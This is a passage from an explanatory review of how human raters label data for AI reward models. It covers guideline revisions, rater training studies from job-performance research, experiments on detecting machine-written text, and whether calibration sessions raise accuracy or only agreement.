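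Labels that raters produced before a guideline was revised can also greatly weaken the revision's effect on a reward model. Suppose a project collects 100 comparisons about children's medicine before it adds a rule that stating a correct dose isn't harmful if the dose is printed on the package, and 100 afterward. Raters choose the response with the dose in 30 of the early comparisons and 95 of the later ones. If the developer trains a reward model on all 200, the best-fitting lead in reward score for the response with the dose is 0.51, compared with 2.94 for the later labels alone.

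Relabeling everything would avoid this problem, but relabeling only the items that the new rule covers is often enough. These should include items on which raters originally agreed, because the raters may have shared a misreading. Relabeling is much easier if the developer stores the guideline version with each label. Without that record, a change in the rules can also look like disagreement between raters.

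Gold items also need updating when a rule changes, because a rater who follows the new rule will fail a gold item whose reference label comes from the old one.

### What remains after the repair

Some disagreement usually remains after a revision, and it may reflect real differences of judgment. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, created seven datasets of 1,500 items each. A pool of 10 professional raters first labeled a pilot sample of about 50 items from each dataset. The researchers collected the raters' questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guideline. Five raters then independently labeled every item, so all the final labels were made under the revised guideline.

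| Dataset | Number of categories | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Billing scenarios | 31 | 0.84 |
| Medical entities | 22 | 0.82 |
| E-commerce images | 24 | 0.81 |
| Image attribution | 3 | 0.59 |
| Match between image and text | 3 | 0.56 |
| Social text | 15 | 0.45 |
| Disease privacy | 2 | 0.39 |

Ke and colleagues say that the revision ensures that the remaining disagreement reflects genuine difficulty instead of inconsistent interpretations. The table gives this some support, since the three datasets with the most categories had the highest agreement. If missing rules were the main problem, one might expect those datasets to have the lowest agreement, because 50 pilot items can't cover every boundary between so many categories.

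But the claim is stronger than the evidence. A type of item that makes up 1% of a dataset has only about a 40% chance of appearing in a pilot sample of 50, so some gaps could easily have survived. The low kappa for disease privacy could also partly reflect uneven category frequencies.

Asking raters for their reasons would be a more direct test. Suppose two raters disagree about a response that gives the correct dose of a medicine. If one counts the leaflet inside the box as part of the package and the other doesn't, the guideline still has a gap. If both accept that the dose is harmless, but one likes the response's long list of warnings and the other finds it tiresome, they are following the same rule and differ in their opinion of the response.

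Adding a rule that defines "package" would settle the first disagreement, and adding a rule that prefers shorter answers would settle the second. Higher agreement after a revision therefore doesn't prove that the original disagreement came from a gap. A developer who wants to learn what users like should not add the rule about length.

Language models might help find missing rules. Ke and colleagues built a system that compares an item a model labeled wrongly with two similar items it labeled correctly, then asks a model to describe how the first differs from the other two. The system keeps a rule only if more than one error leads to a similar rule. It adds these rules to the models' prompts, but people who write guidelines could also review them for use with human raters.

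This approach could miss mistakes that the raters share. The system counts a model's answer as correct if at least two of the five human raters gave it. If all five misread the guideline in the same way, the system would count a model's correct answer as wrong, and might then write a rule that repeats the raters' mistake.

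## Does training raters make their ratings more accurate?

Raters have to learn to apply even a complete guideline. Most experiments on teaching this skill come from psychologists who study job performance ratings, such as the scores supervisors give their staff. Employers use these scores to decide whom to promote, and researchers have tried to improve them through training since at least the early 1950s.

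### Measuring accuracy with filmed performances

Nobody knows an ordinary employee's correct score, so researchers film performances and ask experts for reference scores. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) used films by the psychologist Walter Borman, in which actors play managers talking to a problem employee for five to nine minutes.

Borman asked five judges how closely different skills are related in real managers. He used their answers to generate profiles for eight managers, with an intended score on each of seven skills, or dimensions, and prepared scripts to match. Fourteen experts then studied the scripts and rated each filmed manager from 1 to 7. Their average ratings, which became the reference scores, were close to the intended ones (the median correlation was 0.93).

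A rater's total error doesn't show what kind of mistakes she makes. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, divided it into four components. Suppose a rater scores two managers on two dimensions, how well they structure the conversation and how well they build rapport:

| | Manager A | Manager B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure: reference | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
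| Structure: rater | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Rapport: reference | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Rapport: rater | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average: reference | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average: rater | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

Let y_ij be the rater's score for performance i on dimension j, and x_ij the reference score. A bar marks an average, so ȳ_i is the rater's average for one performance, ȳ_j her average for one dimension, and ȳ her average over everything. The components are:

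| Component | What the rater gets wrong | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The general level of the scores | (ȳ − x̄)² | 1.00 |
| Differential elevation | Which performances are better overall | Average over i of [(ȳ_i − ȳ) − (x̄_i − x̄)]² | 0.25 |
| Stereotype accuracy | What the group as a whole is good and bad at | Average over j of [(ȳ_j − ȳ) − (x̄_j − x̄)]² | 0.25 |
| Differential accuracy | What each performance in particular is good and bad at | Average over i and j of [(y_ij − ȳ_i − ȳ_j + ȳ) − (x_ij − x̄_i − x̄_j + x̄)]² | 1.00 |

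Lower values are better for all four, despite the names of the last two. They add up to 2.50, the average squared difference between the rater's four scores and the reference scores. This rater is a point too generous overall. She also puts Manager A ahead of Manager B when they should tie, and doesn't see that the two are better at structure than at rapport. Her remaining error comes mostly from missing how bad A is at rapport.

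Which component of accuracy matters depends on how an employer will use the ratings. Dickinson (1986), in *Performance Ratings*, links differential elevation to choosing someone for promotion, stereotype accuracy to choosing training for a whole group, and differential accuracy to giving one person useful feedback.

Errors in elevation and stereotype accuracy don't affect which of two AI responses a rater prefers. Training that only makes raters stricter would therefore make their scores more accurate without changing their choices between responses.

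Many studies use simpler measures, such as the average distance between a rater's scores and the reference scores. Another, which researchers often call Borman's differential accuracy, is the correlation between the two sets of scores on each dimension. A rater who scores everyone two points too high does badly on distance but has a perfect correlation.

### Warning raters about common errors

Early training programs mostly warned raters about typical errors such as leniency and halo. Lenient raters consistently give scores that are too high. Halo occurs when a rater's general impression influences the scores on every dimension, so that a likable manager also gets high marks for structure. In one of the simplest programs, a trainer showed managers a set of ratings with a halo pattern and advised them not to cluster their own ratings.

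Pulakos tested a more elaborate version. Raters watched a film, scored the manager in it and saw everyone's scores on a flip chart. They discussed why the scores differed. The trainer then pointed out errors such as halo and leniency and led a discussion of how to avoid them.

Researchers often judged these programs by whether the ratings showed less halo or leniency, assuming that accuracy would also improve. This assumption looked doubtful once they began to check ratings against reference scores. According to Dickinson, Borman found that telling raters to avoid these errors changed the pattern of their ratings without making them more accurate. Pulakos cites a summary of four studies in which ratings with more halo were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

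One explanation is that some of the patterns were real. The experts gave the first of Borman's managers low scores on all five dimensions that Pulakos used, from 1.50 for rapport to 2.79 for structure. A rater who gives him a 2 on every dimension shows a perfect halo pattern, but her average error is only 0.47 points. If she responds to a warning about halo by giving him a 4 for structure and for motivating the employee, her average error grows to 0.84 points.

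Cronbach's mathematics gives a more general reason. Suppose that the reference scores have a standard deviation of σ_x, that the rater's scores have one of σ_y, and that the correlation between them is r. If we set aside any difference in their averages, the average squared error is:

σ_y² + σ_x² − 2rσ_xσ_y

This is smallest when σ_y = rσ_x, so a rater who can't distinguish performances well should keep her scores close together. Suppose the reference scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the rater's correlation with them is 0.4:

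| How the rater spreads her scores | Standard deviation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| As widely as the reference scores | 1.5 | 2.70 |
| The best spread for her level of skill | 0.6 | 1.89 |
| The same score for everyone | 0 | 2.25 |

If a rater's scores correlate below 0.5 with the experts' scores and are spread just as widely, she is less accurate than a rater who gives everyone the average. The same formula applies to the differences between the scores one person receives on several dimensions. Telling a rater to spread those scores out without teaching her to see the differences better can therefore add error.

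Developers give similar warnings to people who rate AI outputs, for example not to prefer an answer just because it is long. The job-performance experiments suggest that such a warning could make raters penalize long answers that are better, though they don't show that it does. A warning may work better when the developer knows that the bias is real and large.

### Teaching a shared standard

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters what to look for and what each score means. The "frame of reference" is the shared standard that they should all have afterwards. Pulakos's version had these steps:

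1. The trainer explains that a job has several dimensions and that raters should watch for behavior relevant to each.
2. Raters receive the rating scales and discuss the definition of each dimension.
3. The trainer describes behavior that would deserve, say, a 7, a 5 or a 2.
4. Raters watch a practice film and score it.
5. The group discusses its scores, and the trainer tells raters how accurate they were.

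Pulakos randomly assigned 108 students to error training, this program (which she called accuracy training), a combination of the two, or no training. Each program took about an hour and a half and used the same two practice films. The students then rated the other six managers.

Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy or leniency. Both groups had practiced on the same films with the same scales, so extra familiarity with the task can't explain the difference between them.

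Raters who received the combined training were less accurate than those who received accuracy training alone. The warnings about errors may have distracted them or made them second-guess correct scores. Or they may have had less time to learn the standard, since the combined program was no longer than the others.

Two reviews have pooled the results of many such experiments. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared how four kinds of training, including error training and frame-of-reference training, affected halo, leniency, and the accuracy of ratings and observation. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the analysis of frame-of-reference training with more than four times as many studies. Both teams concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate.

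Roch and colleagues also found that the size of the improvement depends on how researchers measure accuracy. It was largest for Borman's differential accuracy and for behavioral accuracy, which concerns what the person being rated did. Two reviews could therefore report different average benefits for equally effective training if the studies they cover used different measures.

The result for Borman's measure is encouraging for comparison tasks. The measure reflects how well raters order performances on each dimension, regardless of how generous they are overall. Ordering performances this way is close to deciding which of two responses is more accurate or clearer.

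### Which part of the training helps?

Frame-of-reference training combines explanations, practice and feedback, and many experiments compared it with control groups that received very little training. Hauenstein and McCusker (2017), in *Rater training*, used a stricter control group to separate the effects of these parts. Repeated practice ratings made raters more accurate, and feedback on them increased the benefit. The training content made raters agree with each other more, but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

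One possible reason is that lessons can leave raters sharing the same wrong interpretation, whereas feedback on a practice film would reveal the error.

An earlier Virginia Tech thesis, *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, provides similar evidence. One of its control groups received numerical feedback on accuracy but no lecture, and the results suggested that the feedback alone improved some types of accuracy.

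The content of the training played a larger role in a second experiment by Pulakos. In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (1984), she randomly assigned 144 students to six groups. Half the students evaluated the managers on seven-point scales, and the others counted how often each manager did certain things, from 0 to "3 or more".

Some students using each form received training in evaluation, which was much like her earlier accuracy training. Others received training in counting, in which they memorized a list of relevant behaviors, wrote it down from memory, and learned to keep a mental tally while they watched. A control group did an unrelated role-play exercise. The table gives the average distance from the reference scores, so lower numbers are better. The two rows use different scales and can't be compared.

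| Rating form | Evaluation training | Counting training | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point evaluation | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Count of behaviors | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Training worked best when it matched the form. Agreement between raters followed a similar pattern, but with 24 students per group, most of those differences were too small to be statistically significant.

The results in the bottom row suggest that practice and feedback alone are not enough. Students in both trained groups practiced counting on two films and then heard the correct counts. Those whose lessons had been about evaluation did no better than the control group, while those whose lessons had been about counting made half as much error.

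Several things could explain why this differs from the 2017 result. Two practice films may be too few for feedback to work. The counting lessons also weren't purely explanation, since memorizing a list and reciting it is a kind of practice. And the evaluation lessons may have done some harm by encouraging students to form a general impression when they needed to remember details; Pulakos suggests something similar.

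There is good reason to give raters practice with feedback, and to have them practice the exact judgment they will make later. Someone who has learned to score responses from 1 to 5 may not be ready to check whether each claim in a response has a source. Explanations may still be useful.

Explanations may also not need to be specific to one job. In two small experiments, with 58 students and 45 working adults, researchers tested raters twice before giving them fairly general training materials. Accuracy rose more after the training than it did between the first two tests, so repeating the test can't fully account for the improvement. The experiments don't show which part of the training helped.

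### Better at noticing poor performance

*Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) combined data from four earlier studies to examine where frame-of-reference training has its effect. The 471 participants, students at three US universities, each rated two films of executives in an assessment center, where candidates do simulated work tasks in front of trained judges. The judges had rated one executive below average on most dimensions and the other above average.

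Trained and untrained students gave the stronger executive similar scores, but untrained students gave the weaker one higher scores than trained students did on five of the six ratings. The difference between the two executives accounted for 55% of the variation in trained students' ratings but only 34% in untrained students' ratings, which depended more on the individual rater.

This suggests that training mainly helps raters recognize poor performance. If the same holds for AI outputs, training should help raters catch bad responses more than it helps them choose between two good ones, so it would be less useful to a developer comparing two strong models.

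The evidence for this is limited. The study included only one weak and one strong performance, so any other difference between the two executives could have affected the ratings. Gorman and colleagues also analyzed the ratings themselves instead of their distance from the reference scores, and a lower score for a weak performer isn't always more accurate.

The untrained students in the control group heard the definitions of the dimensions and watched a general video about assessing performance, but they didn't practice on a film. Practice is the element of training that Hauenstein and McCusker found to increase accuracy, so some of the difference that Gorman and colleagues attribute to a shared standard may come from practice. They acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

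The location of the training made almost no difference, accounting for 0.3% of the variation in trained students' ratings and 1.4% in the control group's. The sessions followed the same written procedure at all three universities, so a developer with several labeling sites could reasonably hope for consistent results if every site follows the same script.

### Experienced raters and lasting effects

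The benefit of training is less clear for raters who already know the work. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The study found no significant effect of training on agreement between the surgeons, either at first or after a delay, or on how well the assessment tools worked. The surgeons may already have shared a standard. The experiment was also small enough to miss a modest benefit, and it didn't compare the surgeons' ratings with reference ratings.

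Few of these experiments tested how long the benefits last. Pulakos's students rated the films in the same experiment as their training, and she left open whether the training would help with ratings over six months or a year.

Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, compared several training programs in one group of 85 students and another of 42 employees. Participants became better at observing behavior with each test, including a follow-up, but the type of training made no difference to this improvement. It may have come from taking the tests.

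Other results from the study favored training. Participants who received a program combining four kinds of training gave task performance ratings that were closer to the experts' than the other groups' ratings were. This doesn't fit well with Pulakos's finding that adding error training reduced accuracy, but the combined program included more than hers, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Error training on its own taught people more about rating biases, though, as in the earlier experiments, knowing about a bias is different from rating accurately.

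Unlike supervisors, who have to remember months of behavior, raters of AI outputs usually judge a response as soon as they have read it. But they may do the job for months after their training, and these experiments provide little evidence about whether they will still apply the same standard by then.

### How far this carries over to AI outputs

In both cases, a person studies a complex performance, judges it on several dimensions and tries to match a standard that someone else has set. But the cases differ in several ways that make the size of training's benefit hard to predict.

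Most participants were students, and in the 2024 study 60% to 77% of them, depending on the university, had never rated anyone's performance. Beginners have more to learn than people who judge AI outputs for a living, and the surgeons' results are another reason to expect training to help experienced raters less.

The students also watched short films that they couldn't keep in front of them while they rated. Part of the theory behind frame-of-reference training is that clear categories help people notice and remember relevant behavior. A written response stays on the screen, so help with memory should matter less. Like a clear guideline, training in a standard also can't supply missing knowledge. (Experiments on judging text are the subject of the next section.)

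Researchers also chose dimensions that people could learn quickly. Pulakos dropped two of Borman's seven dimensions, reacting to stress and obtaining information, partly because students in a trial run had trouble telling their levels apart. An AI developer can't drop "helpful" from a guideline just because raters find it hard to judge, so these experiments may overstate how well training works on the vaguest criteria.

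The most important limit is that the trained raters had often learned the standard behind the reference scores, while the control group had to guess it, as in the wheelchair-access experiment. Here, the trained raters learned it by hearing the correct scores for practice films. In the 2024 study, the reference scores were a consensus among three graduate students.

The job-performance research is therefore good evidence that raters can learn to apply someone else's standard in an hour or two. A developer who wants to know whether a response is true or useful needs reference labels from people who didn't help design the training. Otherwise, a mistake in the trainer's standard would make every rater less accurate while raising their measured accuracy.

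## Does training help people judge machine-written text?

Experiments that train people to recognize machine-written text avoid the main weakness of the job-performance research. Whether a person or a language model wrote a passage is a matter of fact, so a rater can't score higher just by adopting the trainer's opinions. But recognizing machine-written text is a different skill from judging its quality. A rater may be sure that a chatbot wrote an answer without knowing whether the answer is true. And when developers ask raters to compare two responses, models have usually written both.

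### Three short lessons on GPT-3

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, from 2021, tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could recognize text written by GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. Each worker read five short passages of one type (stories, news articles or recipes) and rated each as "definitely" or "possibly" written by a human or a machine. Untrained workers were right 58% of the time when the machine-written passages came from GPT-2. With GPT-3 they were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

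The researchers then gave 1,170 new workers one of three short lessons before the GPT-3 task:

- Instructions told workers to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
- Examples let workers judge three practice passages. After each one, they saw the correct answer and a short explanation.
- Comparison gave workers three pairs of passages, each with one human and one machine author, followed by the same explanations.

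| Lesson | Accuracy | Stories | News | Recipes | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Only the examples produced a statistically significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant for any single type of text. With 130 workers per lesson and type of text, the experiment could have missed modest gains.

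The examples increased workers' confidence more than their accuracy. With stories, workers caught 53% of the machine-written passages, up from 36%, and the published figures imply that they wrongly suspected about 40% of the human-written ones before and after. With news, they caught 45%, up from 37%, but their false alarms rose by about as much. Workers seem to have learned something about machine-written stories from the examples, but mostly to have become more suspicious of news.

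The examples did change what workers paid attention to. In samples of 150 explanations, the share of comments about a passage's content rose from 25% to 50%, while comments about its form, such as grammar and style, became less common. This was probably an improvement, since GPT-3 already wrote fluently, but people can focus on the content and still miss an error in it.

### Practice with an incentive

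Three practice passages may be too few. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had University of Pennsylvania students play many rounds of a detection game. Each passage began with human-written text and usually switched to machine-written text. Players saw one sentence at a time and tried to stop at the first machine-written one. They earned five points for the exact sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping early.

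The players came from two sections of a course on artificial intelligence. One section received basic instructions and fixed course credit for 30 minutes of play. The other received a detailed guide to spotting machine-written text, with annotated examples, and credit that depended on points. Scores rose as students played more rounds in the section with the guide and the incentive (a correlation of 0.42), but not in the other section (−0.06).

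The cause of the improvement is unclear. The researchers introduced the guide and the incentive together and compared existing class sections instead of assigning students at random. Students who earned credit by the point also had a reason to play much longer, since full credit required 500 points, or about 240 rounds at the average score. If weaker players gave up sooner, average scores in later rounds would have risen even without any learning.

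Of all the answers in an exit survey, having read the guide best predicted a player's score, although keen students may have been more likely to read it. The incentive also led some students to earn points without effort by always choosing the last sentence, and the researchers had to remove their answers.

Players in both sections saw the true author of every sentence after each round. Feedback alone therefore did little for students who received the same credit regardless of how well they played.

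### Feedback on its own

A more recent experiment tested the effect of feedback alone and found a clear benefit. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, randomly assigned 254 native Czech speakers to learn the right answer either after every trial or only at the end. Each trial showed two passages of about 100 words that continued the same text, one by the original author and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants with immediate feedback identified the human author 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. The immediate-feedback group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial, while the other group showed no significant change.

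Feedback also weakened participants' mistaken tendency to assume that a human had written whichever passage they found easier to read. Without feedback, they were partly judging authorship by quality, and their odds of identifying the human passage were almost eight times as high when they found it the easier one to read. With feedback, the ratio fell to 3.4.

Average confidence was about the same in both groups, but participants without feedback made the most errors when they were most certain, and were then right less than half the time. Those with feedback did much better when they felt certain. This is a more useful result than the one for GPT-3, where the examples made people more confident without making them much more accurate.

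The difference from the Pennsylvania result may come from the task, since choosing between two complete passages is easier than finding a boundary one sentence at a time. Motivation may also matter, since many of the Czech participants were volunteers and Milička and colleagues excluded 33 people who failed attention checks.

One model generated all the machine-written passages from one prompt, using a setting that made it choose the most probable next word. In the published example, the narrator loves mushrooms, then loves their smell, their shape and their colors. Participants may have learned to spot this kind of repetition. The experiment didn't test whether they could recognize text from another model or would still do well a month later.

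### People who already use language models

Some people become good at recognizing machine-written text without training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read 60 nonfiction articles, half of them by GPT-4o, and gave them no feedback. The five who often used language models for writing averaged about 94% accuracy, while the four who didn't use them for writing averaged about 52%.

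Russell and colleagues began with five freelancers, one of whom edited machine-written text every day and made almost no mistakes in judging it. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did well, so the first person's result is less likely to have been a fluke. But nine people is a small sample, and someone who edits for a living may have been an unusually careful reader before using a chatbot. The study is therefore better evidence about whom to hire than about the effects of training.

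It also shows that a cue can stop working when the model changes. One of the five experts relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. On articles by Anthropic's Claude, this person's detection rate fell from 97% to 80%, and false alarms rose from zero to 30%. Another expert, who relied on signs of informality, caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when the researchers prompted o1-pro to sound more human. The group's majority vote was still wrong on only one of 300 articles.

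A developer that trains raters to spot the typical faults of its current model would face the same problem. For example, the raters might keep looking for invented citations after a new model had stopped inventing them and started misreporting real ones.

### Teaching a rule before the work starts

Some labeling tasks have a written rule that raters can learn, which makes them closer to checking an AI response against a guideline. In relation extraction, workers mark facts that a sentence states about a person, such as where she was born or where she lives. Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, trained workers for this task with a procedure they call gated instruction:

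1. The worker reads a definition of each relation and labels practice sentences. The website explains every mistake immediately, and the worker can't continue until she has corrected it.
2. She labels five gold items, chosen because people who misunderstand the criteria tend to get them wrong. She sees the right answers to any she missed. If she fails most of them, she can't do the job.
3. During the main work, she meets more gold items without feedback and must get at least 80% of the last ten right.

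The guideline allowed workers to mark only what a sentence stated directly. If a sentence said only that a man worked in Chicago, marking Chicago as his home was an error, even if he probably lived there.

Another team had collected crowd labels for the same 10,000 sentences. That team used gold items and a majority vote of five workers, but not this tutorial. Liu and colleagues checked both sets of labels on a random sample of 200 sentences. In the table, precision is the share of marked relations that were correct, recall is the share of correct relations that workers marked, and F1 combines the two.

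| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier labels | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Gated instruction | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Half of the relations in the earlier labels were wrong, compared with 23% under gated instruction. Recall improved much less. We would expect this pattern if the tutorial had taught workers to stop marking plausible guesses.

The better labels also produced a better model. Liu and colleagues trained a relation-extraction model on a large set of automatically generated labels, and it reached an F1 of 0.40. Adding the other team's labels raised the F1 to 0.43, and adding the gated-instruction labels raised it to 0.47.

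The gain in label quality is large, but training may account for only part of it. Gated instruction also removed poor workers, and its checks were stricter than the earlier team's. The two projects recruited different workers at different times and combined their answers differently. Liu and colleagues also judged label quality themselves, initially agreeing with each other on 87% of the sample. An experiment could isolate the tutorial's effect by randomly assigning workers to take it or skip it and removing no one for poor work.

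### Teaching a strategy

Some tasks can't be reduced to a short rule, and a beginner's main difficulty is deciding how to start. *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared five kinds of training for complex web searches that workers could approach in many ways. The training included worked examples, practice and reviewing other people's work. Worked examples by experts were better than the other kinds on nearly every measure.

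This makes sense for search, because a person who practices alone may keep repeating a poor strategy, while an expert's example can show her one she would never have tried. Raters in the job-performance experiments, where practice with feedback mattered most, had less need to discover a method because they only had to watch a film and fill in a form.

The workers in this experiment solved problems, whereas raters judge solutions produced by other people or models. The result should still be relevant to raters who verify claims online. A worked example for them would need to include the searches an expert made and the sources she rejected, because a correct label with a one-line reason wouldn't show them how the expert checked the claim.

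### Training without an untrained group

Researchers who evaluate AI outputs often describe how they trained their raters. But if they had no untrained group for comparison, as in OpenAI's 2020 project, the description doesn't show whether the training worked.

In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowd workers took a detailed tutorial with examples of each type of error, then marked errors in texts that models had written from structured data. Agreement between workers on the errors they marked had an F1 of 0.44. This score alone does not show whether the tutorial improved agreement, or by how much.

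Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, gave raters a tutorial and a quiz before they judged models' feedback on short stories. Agreement varied widely between questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.95 for whether the feedback was praise or a suggestion, 0.40 for whether following a suggestion would improve the story, and 0.15 for whether raters agreed with model feedback that called a story perfect. All the raters had taken the same tutorial, so the differences must come largely from the questions. Some of the disagreement may also reflect taste.

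The study's method could be adapted for a proper test, however. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately damaged many of the stories, for example by deleting a sentence or swapping two, so they knew of a likely fault in each damaged story without relying on anyone's opinion of the writing. A developer could plant similar faults in chatbot answers, give the tutorial to a random half of the raters and count how many faults each group found.

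### Which tasks respond to training?

Training seems to help most when a trainer can state the rule or point to the cue. A trainer can explain a rule like "Don't mark a city as someone's home unless the sentence says so" in seconds, then use a few practice sentences to find out who has misunderstood it. The evidence is indirect, since these experiments differed in their raters and methods as well as their tasks.

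Training is unlikely to help much if the people running it can't explain why their own labels are right. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each of nine language tasks. One task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. The majority vote of five workers matched the reference labels on 80% of pairs, while BERT, an early language model trained on 364,000 labeled pairs, matched 89%. Nangia and Bowman had found it difficult to write short instructions that fit the labels, and the 20 examples apparently didn't make up for that. BERT matched only 78% when it trained on 1,000 pairs, so the workers weren't simply bad at learning.

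A few examples also can't replace years of studying grammar. On a task about whether sentences were grammatically acceptable, the crowd workers, who were given 20 examples, scored 66 on a scale where 100 is perfect, while linguistics PhD students had scored 71 in an earlier study. The difference is modest, and the two groups judged different samples.

Training can sometimes make up for a lack of knowledge by teaching people how to look things up. A rater who doesn't know the maximum dose of a child's fever medicine can learn to check the manufacturer's leaflet, and the search experiment suggests that a worked example would be a good way to teach her. But this only works if a reliable source contains the answer and the rater can understand it. To find a subtle mistake in a new mathematical proof, she would need to be a mathematician.

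## Do calibration sessions raise accuracy or only agreement?

In a calibration session, raters judge the same items, compare their answers and settle the differences. This resembles the practice rounds in frame-of-reference training, except that often nobody has a reference score to share. If raters can only check their answers against each other's, they may agree more without being right more often.

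### How a session works

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, used a simple calibration session. They hired five master's students, all native speakers of Norwegian, to compare the fluency of responses from three language models. In the guideline, they asked the students to ignore factual accuracy and gave examples of phrases that sound translated from English. Each student judged 10 practice examples, and the group then discussed its disagreements in a seminar. Afterward, each student judged the same 300 pairs of responses, which took 15 to 20 hours.

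A more complete session would have these steps:

1. Everyone rates the same items alone, and the organizer saves the answers.
2. The organizer shows the answers side by side. The group looks at the items that split it, and at a few that didn't, in case everyone made the same mistake.
3. Raters explain their answers by pointing to words in the response and in the guideline.
4. Someone with authority over the guideline rules on each item, or decides that more than one answer is acceptable.
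5. The organizer writes down each ruling with its reason, and revises the guideline if it had a gap.
6. Raters independently judge a fresh set of items.

Suppose the Norwegian raters split over two responses, one with a spelling mistake and one with a correctly spelled phrase that sounds like English. The guideline lists both faults without ranking them. A ruling that the unnatural phrase is worse would settle this pair. The fresh items would show whether raters can apply the ruling to other phrases.

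### How agreement can rise on its own

Raters may defer to a confident or senior colleague. In the earlier example, five independent raters were each right 75% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 90% of items. If four of them start copying the fifth after a session, agreement rises to 100% and each rater is as accurate as before, but the majority vote is right only 75% of the time.

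A group can also settle on a cue that is easy to apply. If raters can't agree on which answers are helpful, they might decide to favor answers that cite a source. They would agree more often but also reward false citations. A general shift toward one label also raises chance agreement. If two raters each go from labeling 70% of items "yes" to labeling 85% "yes", their chance agreement rises from 58% to 75%.

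A session looks even more effective when agreement is measured on the items that raters have just discussed. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two raters judged 120 recorded runs of AI agents and agreed on only 65.0% of them for one of the questions. After one meeting about the criteria, which led to a revised guideline, they independently relabeled all 120 runs on that question, and agreement rose to 74.2%.

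The researchers planned this step in advance and didn't keep holding meetings until they reached a target, which makes the increase in agreement more credible. But the raters had seen every run before. Kappa after the meeting was only 0.31, because both raters said "yes" at least 69% of the time and would have agreed on about 63% of runs by chance. The increase in agreement doesn't show whether the new labels were more accurate than the old ones.

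Agreement with a group's consensus can also be misleading. Excluding ties, the Norwegian raters matched their group's consensus 83.2% of the time. But if each rater's own vote counts toward the consensus, five people choosing at random between two responses would match it 69% of the time.

Ke and colleagues also defend their revised guideline by pointing out that all five raters gave different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because raters who shared a misreading would still agree. And in the three datasets with only two or three categories, five raters who each chose one category could not all have given different labels.

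Researchers may treat a group's consensus as the correct answer. In *MiraMind* (2025), which tests how language models reason about mental health, the evaluators settled their disagreements by discussion, and the researchers then compared an automated grader's judgments with the agreed labels. Discussion is a reasonable way to get one label per item, but if the less confident evaluator gave way on a case she had judged correctly, the same correct judgment from the grader would be counted as an error.

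### What a sound test needs

A sound test of a calibration session would have raters independently judge new items, so that they can't just remember the session's rulings. Researchers would score their judgments against reference labels from outside the group. The test should also include raters who spend the same time practicing alone, since practice can improve accuracy without any discussion.

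*Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi et al., 2026) came closer than most studies to testing whether calibration raises accuracy or only agreement. Seven graduate students in clinical programs judged chatbot responses to people seeking mental health support, working independently before and after a calibration workshop. The researchers measured each student's improvement against labels from three experts, so students couldn't raise their scores just by agreeing with each other.

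The students the researchers kept on the panel matched the experts on 78.8% of judgments. That figure measures the panel's accuracy, not how much the workshop improved it. The experts had also written the scoring scheme and the training material, so a high match shows that the students had learned the experts' standard. If the later round reused items from the workshop, any improvement would be partly due to memory.

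Reference labels that don't come from raters are sometimes possible even for a quality like fluency. Samuel and colleagues trained an automatic fluency scorer partly on pairs made by translating a Norwegian sentence into English and back, treating the original as more fluent. Similar pairs could test raters, because whether a sentence was machine-translated doesn't depend on any rater's opinion. A few of the translated sentences will, however, read as well as the originals.

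The test also needs many more items than the discussion. If a rater is right 75% of the time, her score on 10 items has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Even with 100 new items before the session and another 100 after it, the standard error of the change would be about 6 points, so a real gain of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Reading one opposing argument

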